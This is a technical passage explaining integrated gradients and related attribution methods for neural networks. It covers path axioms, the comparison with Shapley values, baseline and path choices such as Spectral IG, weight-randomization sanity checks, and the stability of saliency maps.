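Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γ′ᵢ(t) dt

These are the *path methods*, and all of them satisfy completeness. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), a path that raises x₁ before x₂ gives the attributions (0, 6), because raising x₁ does nothing while x₂ is still zero. The opposite order gives (6, 0), and the straight line gives (3, 3).

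Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrating along a straight line. They first concluded, from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on dividing the cost of a joint project, that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They then claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry, except for averages over several paths. Later work found both claims false as stated.

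Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value. From (0, 0) to (2, 3), the features end at different values, so the path may curve. One of the curved paths they constructed runs through the points (t² + t, t² + 2t) in this case, and becomes straight whenever the axiom applies. On the product x₁x₂, it gives attributions of about 3.17 and 2.83, which still add up to 6. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would keep the straight line unless another path is justified. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a path that adapts to the network to reduce noise, and proves that this method also preserves symmetry.

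Lundstrom and colleagues found the fault in the first claim. In a cost-sharing problem, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Friedman's theorem relies on both facts, and neither holds for a neural network, whose score can fall as well as rise. Once negative attributions are allowed, paths that double back satisfy the four axioms too. Suppose a path for x₁x₂ goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). When x₁ falls from 1 to 0 while x₂ is 1, x₁'s attribution drops by 1. The final attributions are (−1, 2). They are complete, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

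To exclude such results, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) are path methods in which no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value, and averages of such methods.

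*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then repaired the argument for the straight line using an axiom from earlier work. This axiom, *affine scale invariance*, says that changing a feature's units must not change its attribution. A temperature, for example, should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Every feature that changes can therefore be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These features then all start at 0 and end at 1, so by symmetry they must rise together, which makes the path a straight line. The path stays straight when converted back to the original units. The curved path of Lerma and Lucas fails this axiom because its bend depends on the difference between two features' values, which changes with the units.

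Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that other sets of axioms also lead to IG. One set replaces symmetry with *proportionality*, which requires each feature's share to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This is fair for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit it seems less natural for the inputs of a machine-learning model. They doubt that any single method is best, and expect that properties suited to other purposes would rule out IG.

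Sarpong and Commey object that every such proof fixes both the class of methods and the path in advance. They are right about the class but overstate the problem with the path, because the proof from proportionality starts from baseline methods in general and derives the straight line. Still, anyone who rejects one of the extra axioms can use another path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that once a path is chosen, a short list of axioms leaves only one way to divide the score along it, and treats the choice of path as the real question.

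### Comparison with Shapley values

The exception that Sundararajan and colleagues allowed for, averaging over several paths, includes a well-known competitor. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, comes from switching the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. Each feature gets the change in the score at its own switch, averaged over all possible orders. For n features this is

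sᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley.

For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the two orders give (0, 6) and (6, 0), which average to (3, 3), the same as IG. The two methods give different attributions for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller value, so only x₁ has a nonzero gradient and IG gives (1, 0). With Shapley values, switching the first feature leaves the output at 0 because the other feature is still 0, and switching the second raises the output to 1. Each feature is second in one of the two orders, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues find the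 choice between these answers somewhat subjective. IG attributes the whole output to the feature that limits it along the line, while Shapley values divide it equally because setting either feature to zero would bring the output to zero.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the IG answer in another case, the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with a baseline of zero. IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value splits the output equally, which they consider naive. But here too, setting either feature to zero removes the entire output, so there is a case for an equal split. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes common situations with tabular data in which the two methods agree and others in which they differ.

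For images, Shapley values take much more computation than IG. A greyscale picture of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, against 20 to 300 gradients for IG. The Shapley computation also feeds the network mixtures of the photograph and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in its training data. But IG needs a gradient, so unlike Shapley values, it doesn't work for models such as ensembles of decision trees.

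People also use the name "Shapley value" for calculations with quite different results. One version defines v(S) as the model's average score over the data points that share the input's values for the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this version can violate sensitivity(b). In their example, the model computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. The input is (5, 5), but almost all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. Either feature's value is enough to single out the input, so whichever is added first gets the entire difference of 22.5. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 11.25, even though the model never uses x. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no weight, but this version still gave them non-zero attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

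### What the 2017 paper found with the method

Sundararajan and colleagues tried IG on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In the one image they showed, the attributions computed with a black baseline concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. The edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. They hoped such maps would help specialists decide borderline cases, but did not test this.

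For text, they trained a network to predict what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. The attributions mostly agreed with rules that people already used, such as "how many" for a number, and suggested a new one, "total number". They also showed that in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" contributed to the yes/no prediction, although a name has nothing to do with the type of answer. Sundararajan and colleagues call this an undesirable correlation, but they don't report replacing the name to see whether the prediction changed, which would have been an easy check. In the translation network, the attributions linked output words to sensible input words, such as the German "morgen" to "morning".

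The chemistry example is the most convincing because it led Sundararajan and colleagues to a fault that they could confirm without the map. The networks predicted whether a molecule would act on a given biological target, from features of its atoms and of pairs of atoms. In one network, several atoms in a molecule got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. They then examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine atom features with pair features. As a result, any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each type, contributed identically to the score, whatever their neighbours were.

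## Choosing the baseline and the path

Integrated gradients divide the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the total. Take F = x₁x₂ at (2, 3) again. The baseline (0, 0) gives the attributions (3, 3). From (1, 1), the line runs through the points (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which averages 2 on this line, and x₁ rises by 1, so its attribution is 2. The gradient for x₂ averages 1.5 and x₂ rises by 2, so its attribution is 3. These attributions add up to 5 because the score rises from 1 to 6. From (2, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so the attributions are (0, 6).

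All of these answers are correct. The last one applies if we take x₁ = 2 as given and want to know what raising x₂ from 0 to 3 adds. Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline where the network's prediction is neutral, ideally near zero, because the attributions then split the output itself among the inputs. They report that a black image has this property for image networks. But (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have an output of 0 and give very different attributions, so a neutral output isn't enough to determine which baseline to use.

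Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or if they present the result as the only correct one. That seems right, but researchers still have to choose a baseline.

### The blind spot

A feature whose value equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, however much the network depends on it. With the baseline (2, 0), x₁ gets zero even though setting it to 0 would remove the entire output.

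*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the effect in maps from Inception V4, a network that classifies photographs. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale didn't highlight the black parts of the animal. If the baseline is another colour, pixels of that colour disappear from the map instead. The paper also imagines a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both 0, blood sugar gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

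There is a reason for the rule, since a feature that is missing from the input should get no credit. The trouble is that black doesn't mean "missing" in a photograph of a whale, and neither does zero in a blood test. An input of all zeros needn't even be black: in the network of Simonyan and colleagues it was the average image. (A later section shows how shifting the inputs by a constant can change a map without changing any prediction.)

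### Other images as baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several replacements for the black image. One is the most distant image, which sets each pixel value to its minimum or maximum, whichever is further from the photograph's. If values run from 0 to 1, every value then differs from its baseline by at least 0.5, so no pixel gets zero attribution just because it matches the baseline. But this baseline still contains information about the photograph, when it is meant to represent a lack of information. For a zebra, it is roughly a negative, with white stripes where the black ones were, and a network might still recognise the animal.

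A blurred copy of the photograph, used as the baseline, keeps the colours and rough layout but removes fine detail. Each pixel's change from the baseline is then its difference from the average of its surroundings. This difference is close to zero in the middle of an evenly coloured patch, so smooth areas get little attribution, as dark areas do with a black baseline. Edges tend to get the highest attributions.

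A uniform noise baseline sets every pixel value at random, so no colour is special. But about 10% of the random values will fall within 0.05 of the true one, and the matching pixel values in the input get almost no attribution. A map made with one noise image therefore has random gaps. Averaging the maps from many noise images fills them in.

### Expected gradients

If people average over many baselines anyway, they can use real photographs. *Expected gradients*, a method by Erion and colleagues, draws the baselines from the training data:

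EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

The average is over training examples x′ and over positions α between 0 and 1. In practice, a program draws one example and one position at a time, computes the gradient there, and averages several hundred results. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the training examples. If the three baselines above were the whole training set, the attributions for x₁x₂ would be the average of the three answers, about (1.67, 4). These add up to 5.67, which is 6 minus the average baseline score of 0.33.

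Absence now means that a pixel's value is unknown and could be any value in the training data. This avoids a blind spot for one fixed colour, but a weaker blind spot can remain. In a model that is a weighted sum, expected gradients give each feature wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and its average in the training data, so a feature with an average value gets zero. In a deep network, the positive and negative differences needn't cancel exactly. The method also needs more samples than ordinary IG to reach the correct total.

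Replacing the training examples with noisy copies of the photograph gives a method close to SmoothGrad. The main differences are that SmoothGrad always takes the gradient at the noisy copy, rather than at a point between the copy and the photograph, and that its gradient-times-input version multiplies the gradient by the noisy copy instead of by the noise.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the most highly attributed pixels with average or blurred values and measured how far the score fell. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test also used blurring, which suggests that such tests favour a baseline that represents missing information the same way the test does. When they instead replaced a box around the centre of the attributions,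 all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise. They didn't name a best baseline, and they warned against picking the one whose map looks most sensible.

Later results suggest weaknesses in both the black image and expected gradients. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary IG with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the network ResNet18. Its main measure, DiffID, compares the network's confidence as pixels are restored in order of attribution with its confidence as they are removed in that order, and a higher score is better. IG scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.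 Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average one. This evidence suggests that black is a poor default for photographs, though it is still standard practice.

Another possibility is to use an edited version of the input, such as the same animal without stripes, which a later section discusses.

### Why the straight line causes trouble

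The attributions also depend on the network's gradients at the points between the baseline and the photograph. These points are darkened copies of the photograph if the baseline is black, noisy copies if it is noise, and blends of two photographs if it is another training photograph. The training data may not have included any images like these, in which case training may not have made the gradients there meaningful.

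These points along the path can also influence the attributions more than the photograph itself does. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the score along the line, it rose steeply near the baseline and then stayed almost flat. Because attributions add up to the total change in score (completeness), most of the attribution in their example came from the darkest copies, which look least like ordinary photographs.

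Researchers have therefore tried other paths. The scores below are DiffID values that Kim and colleagues measured on ImageNet with three networks.

| Method | Path to the photograph | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | All pixels change in proportion | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Blur IG | A heavily blurred copy gradually sharpens | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Guided IG | Pixels with the smallest gradients change first | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
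| IG2 | The path follows steep gradients | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Manifold IG | The path stays among images a generative model can produce | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Spectral IG | Strong patterns appear before weak ones | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Blur IG changes the baseline as well as the path, so its advantage over IG may come from either. Its maps tend to follow the outlines of objects. In an example from *Guided Integrated Gradients*, the Guided IG map for a photograph of a flower pot has less noise outside the pot than the ordinary IG map. But changing a pixel while its gradient is small also keeps its attribution small, and because the total attribution is fixed, the pixels that change later must make up the difference. IG2 is designed to avoid the stretches of the path where the score is saturated. It beat IG on ImageNet and on photographs of pets, but did much worse on photographs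 of flowers, scoring 0.019 against IG's 0.177 with ResNet18.

Manifold IG deals most directly with unfamiliar images. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. It then takes the shortest path between the two images as measured within that code. Manifold IG beat ordinary IG in only two of the nine combinations of data set and network that Kim and colleagues tried, and by less than 0.003. Staying near realistic images may matter less than people assumed, or the autoencoder's images may not have been realistic enough. The method also adds a second model whose errors can affect the attributions.

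### The spectral path

Kim and colleagues published a method called Spectral IG in May 2026. They argue that the straight-line path introduces fine texture and noise at the same rate as the main shapes, and that networks react erratically to fine detail. Their path therefore starts with the broad structure.

To find that structure, they take the difference between the photograph and the baseline in each colour channel and apply singular value decomposition. This standard procedure writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength σ. Suppose a channel has only four pixels and differs from a black baseline by 3 in the top left and bottom right corners and by 1 in the others. The decomposition is

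[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The even pattern has strength 4 and the checkerboard has strength 2. Pattern i is present at position α in the proportion

φᵢ(α) = (α − sᵢ)/ω, kept between 0 and 1, with sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

The strongest pattern, with strength σ₁, always starts at α = 0. The setting ω determines how much the patterns overlap, and at ω = 1 the path is the ordinary straight line. Kim and colleagues use ω = 0.4, so the even pattern is complete at α = 0.4, while the checkerboard starts at α = 0.3 and is complete at α = 0.7. At α = 0.3 all four pixels have the value 1.5, whereas on the straight line they would already differ.

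On the spectral path, the top right pixel climbs to 1.75 before the checkerboard lowers it to its final value of 1. Lundstrom and colleagues' axiom of non-decreasing positivity rules out this kind of overshooting. Let p be the top left pixel and q the top right one, and let the score be q × ReLU(p − 2.25). For pixel values of zero or more, raising q never lowers this score. The straight line gives q an attribution of 0.09, but the spectral path gives it −0.28. The spectral path therefore loses this guarantee, although Kim and colleagues state that it preserves all of IG's axiomatic guarantees. They do prove a kind of symmetry for whole images. If mirroring a photograph never changes the score, mirroring both the photograph and the baseline also mirrors the map.

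Spectral IG had a better DiffID than nine other methods in seven of the nine combinations of data set and network. With ResNet18, Blur IG did better on pets, and both Blur IG and another path method did better on flowers. Kim and colleagues also removed the half of the pixels with the highest attributions from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and retrained the network from scratch. Accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than with any other method, so the pixels removed using Spectral IG had carried more of the useful information. Spectral IG's highest-attribution pixel lay on the object in 66.9% of cases, compared with 64.8% for Blur IG. Spectral IG takes only about 16% longer than ordinary IG.

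The coarse-to-fine order alone doesn't explain the improvement. Another coarse-to-fine path, built from fixed wave patterns, averaged 0.273 over the nine combinations, slightly below ordinary IG, while the spectral path averaged 0.405. The theory doesn't explain the improvement either. A known theorem guarantees that the strongest patterns give the best approximation of the image possible with that number of patterns, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the attributions faithful to the network.

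Much of Spectral IG's advantage also depends on the black baseline. With a black image and ResNet18, Spectral IG scored 0.345 and ordinary IG scored 0.156. With a blurred copy of the input, the scores were 0.314 and 0.304. With the average colour, Guided IG did slightly better than Spectral IG, at 0.332 against 0.325. Replacing the black image with a blurred one therefore gives most of the benefit without a new path, at least on this measure and network. Results were stable when the setting ω was between 0.3 and 0.5, but at 0.6 the ImageNet score with ResNet18 dropped from 0.342 to 0.230.

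### Baselines and paths for text

A darkened photograph is still a picture, but a word's embedding scaled toward zero usually doesn't represent any word. A language model looks up each word's embedding in a fixed table, so it receives only the vectors in that table. The embedding of zeros that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest as a baseline for text is usually not in the table, and neither are the points between it and a real word's embedding, such as half the embedding for "morning".

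One alternative is the embedding of a placeholder used in training, such as the one that stands for a hidden word. This input is familiar from training, but it isn't neutral, because the model has learned a specific response to it, such as predicting the hidden word. An ordinary word such as "the" can also serve as the baseline, but then every "the" in the sentence gets an attribution of zero.

Discretized paths replace the straight line with a series of jumps between points that are at or near the embeddings of real words, so the gradients come from inputs more like those the model was trained on. A word's embedding almost never lies between two others in all of its hundreds of numbers, so if the path stops exactly at real words, some numbers must move back and forth. This creates the same risk of misleading signs as on the spectral path. Using points near the words instead can avoid this.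 Large jumps also make the sum a poorer approximation of the integral, so the completeness check matters even more.

Methods designed for images don't transfer easily to text. Kim and colleagues tried their path on two sets of film reviews with four models. At ω = 0.4 it did worse than ordinary IG with three of them. With one model on longer reviews, for example, it scored 0.155 against 0.228 for ordinary IG. The strongest pattern in a table of embeddings isn't necessarily the most basic part of the meaning. Ordinary IG was only modestly better than gradient times input, and with the largest model it did worse, scoring 0.162 against 0.195.

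### What to report

Because so many choices affect the result, a map without them is hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, which they offer as a suggestion and not an agreed standard. They fill it in for an illustrative IG study of an image classifier:

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Model and target score | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; raw score of the predicted class |
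| Features and how the map displays them | Single pixels |
| Baseline | The photograph, blurred over 30 pixels |
| What absence means | The feature takes its value from that one baseline |
| Path and number of steps | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Both sensitivity axioms, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, symmetry |
| Approximation error and any randomness | Error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
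| Whether the map depends on the trained model | The map changes when the weights become random |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | One score for each |
| Known failures that may apply | Saturation; unfamiliar images along the path |

The list should include the target score because it can matter as much as the path. When Kim and colleagues switched from the class probability to the raw score, their method's DiffID fell in all nine combinations, by 0.129 on average. For expected gradients, the list should also include the source of the training examples, the number of samples and the random seed. For text, it should include the method used to turn the numbers in an embedding into one score per word.

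The checklist includes whether the map shows signed or absolute values and whether the researchers cut off extremes, but the example entry specifies only that the features are pixels. The checklist also omits the score at the baseline, which readers need because the attributions add up to the output minus that score. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 6, so attributions of 2 and 3 look like a mistake unless the report states that the baseline was (1, 1), where the score is 1.

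## Testing whether a map depends on the model and stays stable

Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes whether a map changes when the network's weights become random. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the trained network has to depend on them. A map can look convincing even if it doesn't. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. For the zebra photograph, it would trace every stripe, and a viewer could easily conclude from the result that the network relies on stripes.

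### Random weights and shuffled labels

To test whether a map depends on the weights, Adebayo and colleagues made a map with the trained network, replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, and compared the first map with a new one of the same image. They then randomized the layer below as well, and continued down to the first layer until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. The largest network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

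Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps mainly by two measures. *Rank correlation* compares how the two maps order the pixels by attribution. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The team calculated it for both the signed attributions and their absolute values. *Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches at the same position in both maps, and is 1 for identical maps.

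In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of these labels. Such a network can only memorise its examples, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the two networks' maps are alike, the maps can't explain anything about how the pictures relate to their labels.

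The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. SmoothGrad maps also changed a lot, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that with random weights they became a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, the combination that Selvaraju and colleagues use to recover detail. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of a digit. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which suggests that guided backpropagation fails because it partly reconstructs the input picture.

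The results for IG and for gradient times input depended on the measure of similarity. The outline of a photographed bird was still visible in their maps after the researchers had randomized many layers, and the rank correlation of the absolute values reflected this similarity. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Why the input shows through

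Both methods multiply the pixel value, or its difference from the baseline, by a factor that depends on the weights. So in a picture of a white digit on a black background, with black encoded as 0, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero attributions, whatever the weights are.

A map drawn from absolute values can stay the same even when the signs of the attributions change. Suppose four pixels have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each entry of the gradient is either 1 or −1. With the trained weights the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), so multiplying it by the pixel values gives (1, −2, 3, −4). With random weights the gradient is (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives (1, 2, −3, −4). The absolute values are (1, 2, 3, 4) both times, so their rank correlation is 1, while that of the signed values is 0.2.

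In a model that is a weighted sum, IG with a baseline of zero gives each feature wᵢxᵢ, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the input. (Adebayo and colleagues give half this value, which would violate completeness.) Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a fixed picture by random numbers instead of a gradient, and found that the picture's structure dominated the result, especially when many of its pixels were zero.

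A convolutional layer can also make edges appear in the map without any multiplication by the input. Suppose a filter with the weights −2 and 1 moves along a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. For each neighbouring pair it computes −2 times the left value plus the right value, which gives −1, −1, 1, −3, −3. A ReLU passes only the positive result, and the score is the sum of its outputs. The gradient is then −2 at the third pixel, 1 at the fourth and 0 everywhere else. The map marks the place where the brightness changes, although the filter was never trained. Adebayo and colleagues derive this effect for a network with one convolutional layer and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

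In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the similarity comes from the multiplication by computing IG on an Inception network with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Without the factor, the maps looked random once the top three layers were reset, and SSIM was about half as high. The signed rank correlation was near zero in both versions. They recommend comparing the maps with and without the factor, though the version without it no longer satisfies completeness.

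The problem largely disappeared for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentiment, and reset its layers in the same way. The new word scores had almost nothing in common with the original ones, with or without the factor. According to them, this is because the numbers in an embedding have no visible structure comparable to the outline of a bird, and because positive and negative values partly cancel when they are added up to get one score per word.

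### Objections to the weight test

Sundararajan and Taly, who co-invented IG, objected in 2018 to how Adebayo and colleagues had drawn the maps. They argued that IG passes if the test uses signed attributions, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) agree in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The correlations that Adebayo and colleagues report also support this. IG's attributions do depend on the weights, but someone looking at a map of their absolute values may not be able to tell a trained network from a random one.

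*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the results of these checks depend on the pictures and the task. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map highlights the digit, but an untrained network's map may highlight it too, so the maps may look similar even if the method is sound. Photographs in ImageNet are often similarly simple, with one object in the middle.

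To separate the two explanations, they designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell these from whole digits. Its guided backpropagation maps of whole digits differed clearly from those of an untrained network. In another, they combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with one object from each of two groups of classes, and trained the network to name only the object from the first group. After training, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso, whereas with random weights they highlighted the two photographs alike.

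These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. But they are based on a few example pictures, and the method still failed when the network classified ordinary photographs of single objects. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak. If every method passes on suitable tasks, passing is no reason to prefer one of them.

Whether guided backpropagation passes the test also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) reset the weights of three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed in 15 detections, with a higher score for more change. Guided backpropagation and IG both scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, an older network. On Faster R-CNN, IG scored 5 and guided backpropagation only 1. EfficientDet-D0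 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation has nothing to alter and works like the plain gradient.

Binder and colleagues criticise the use of the similarity scores to rank methods. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical patches give 1, while unrelated patches give 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Random noise is unrelated to everything, so a map full of noise gets an excellent score in the weight test. Plain gradients resemble noise in ReLU networks, which may be part of the reason they do so well. In a test of a different kind, which replaced the highlighted parts of photographs with blurred ones, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG.

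Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the score can't depend on that pixel, whatever the upper layers do. In one experiment they kept the lower layers of VGG-16, an ImageNet network, and randomized the others. Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation showed a lake's surface and a stretch of grass as unimportant both before and after the change.

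Strong signals also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. Binder and colleagues proved that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%.

In some networks, resetting a layer barely changes the output. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer near the top, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The map hardly changed either, as it should if the network still computes much the same thing.

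This argument works best while some trained layers remain. It is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Binder and colleagues don't dispute the basic idea of the test, but want people to use it only to decide whether the weights affect a map at all. They suggest refinements, such as leaving out the part of a map that comes through the skip connections, but admit that these are hard to define for networks in general.

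Passing the test doesn't show that a map is correct, since a program that printed new random numbers for every map would also pass. A failure is more useful, but it applies only to the network and task tested. If a network gives nearly the same map with trained and random weights, that map can't help people find a fault in what the network has learned. The test takes little work because it needs no retraining, and it is best to run it on the network in question, with the maps displayed as people will see them.

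### Shifting the input

A map should also stay the same when only the encoding of the input changes. The function y = 2x outputs 6 at x = 3. If we add 1 to every input, the function y = 2x′ − 2 gives the same outputs as before, including 6 at x′ = 4. Only the zero point of the input scale has changed, as when a thermometer switches from Celsius to kelvins.

| Method | y = 2x at x = 3 | y = 2x′ − 2 at x′ = 4 |
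|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 8 |
| IG, baseline 0 in both | 6 | 8 |
| IG, baseline moved from 0 to 1 | 6 | 6 |

Gradient times input gives a different answer after the shift because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted input. IG with a baseline of 0 also gives a different answer, 8, which is correct for that baseline because the second function rises from −2 at x′ = 0 to 6 at the input. An input of 0 in the new encoding corresponds to −1 in the old one, so the two IG calculations use different baselines. They agree if the baseline is shifted along with the data.

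Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran the same test on a network that recognises handwritten digits. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. If m is added to every input, replacing b with b − w·m keeps the unit's value the same, so the rest of the network needs no change. They used this to convert a network for pixel values from 0 to 1 into one for values from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

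The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input gave different ones. IG failed with a baseline of all zeros, which is black in one encoding and white in the other. It passed with a black image as the baseline, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moves with the shift. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

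They then added a picture of a checkered box to every digit, which shifted the pixels by different amounts. Now IG failed with the black image too, and the boxes appeared in its map. This baseline was a uniform image filled with the lowest value in the data, so it no longer corresponded to the old black image. Adding the boxes to the baseline as well would have fixed this, because the shift cancels in the difference between input and baseline. In practice, this means choosing a picture as the baseline and preprocessing it the same way as the input.

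### Small changes to the picture

Maps can also change when the encoding stays the same and the photograph changes slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, started with 512 photographs that an ImageNet network classified correctly, and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by the same small amount. With a change of 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the label stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. Yet for the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and IG, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attributions stayed in the top 1,000.

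This is still far more than chance, since two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a 224-by-224-pixel photograph would overlap by about 2%. The random changes mainly affected which pixels stood out locally and left the overall shape of the maps much the same. Changes of the same size calculated to alter the map had a much larger effect, and IG was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. People can also manipulate maps by altering the input or the network without changing the predictions.

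The instability arises because the score is not a linear function of the input. For the function max(x₁, x₂), the gradient is (0, 1) at the point (1, 1.001) and (1, 0) at (1.001, 1). The output is 1.001 at both points, but the map moves completely from one feature to the other. Averaging gradients over a path, as IG does, doesn't always help. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG jumps in the same way, because the feature that is larger at the input is also larger all along the path.

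For smooth functions, Ghorbani and colleagues describe the change with the Hessian H, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each input feature. If a small change δ moves the input from x to x + δ, then

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

For a weighted sum, H is zero and the map is perfectly stable. The simplest unstable case is a weighted sum followed by a curved function, S = g(w·x). Every entry of its gradient changes by the same proportion, (w·δ) × g″/g′, where g′ is the slope of g and g″ is its curvature.

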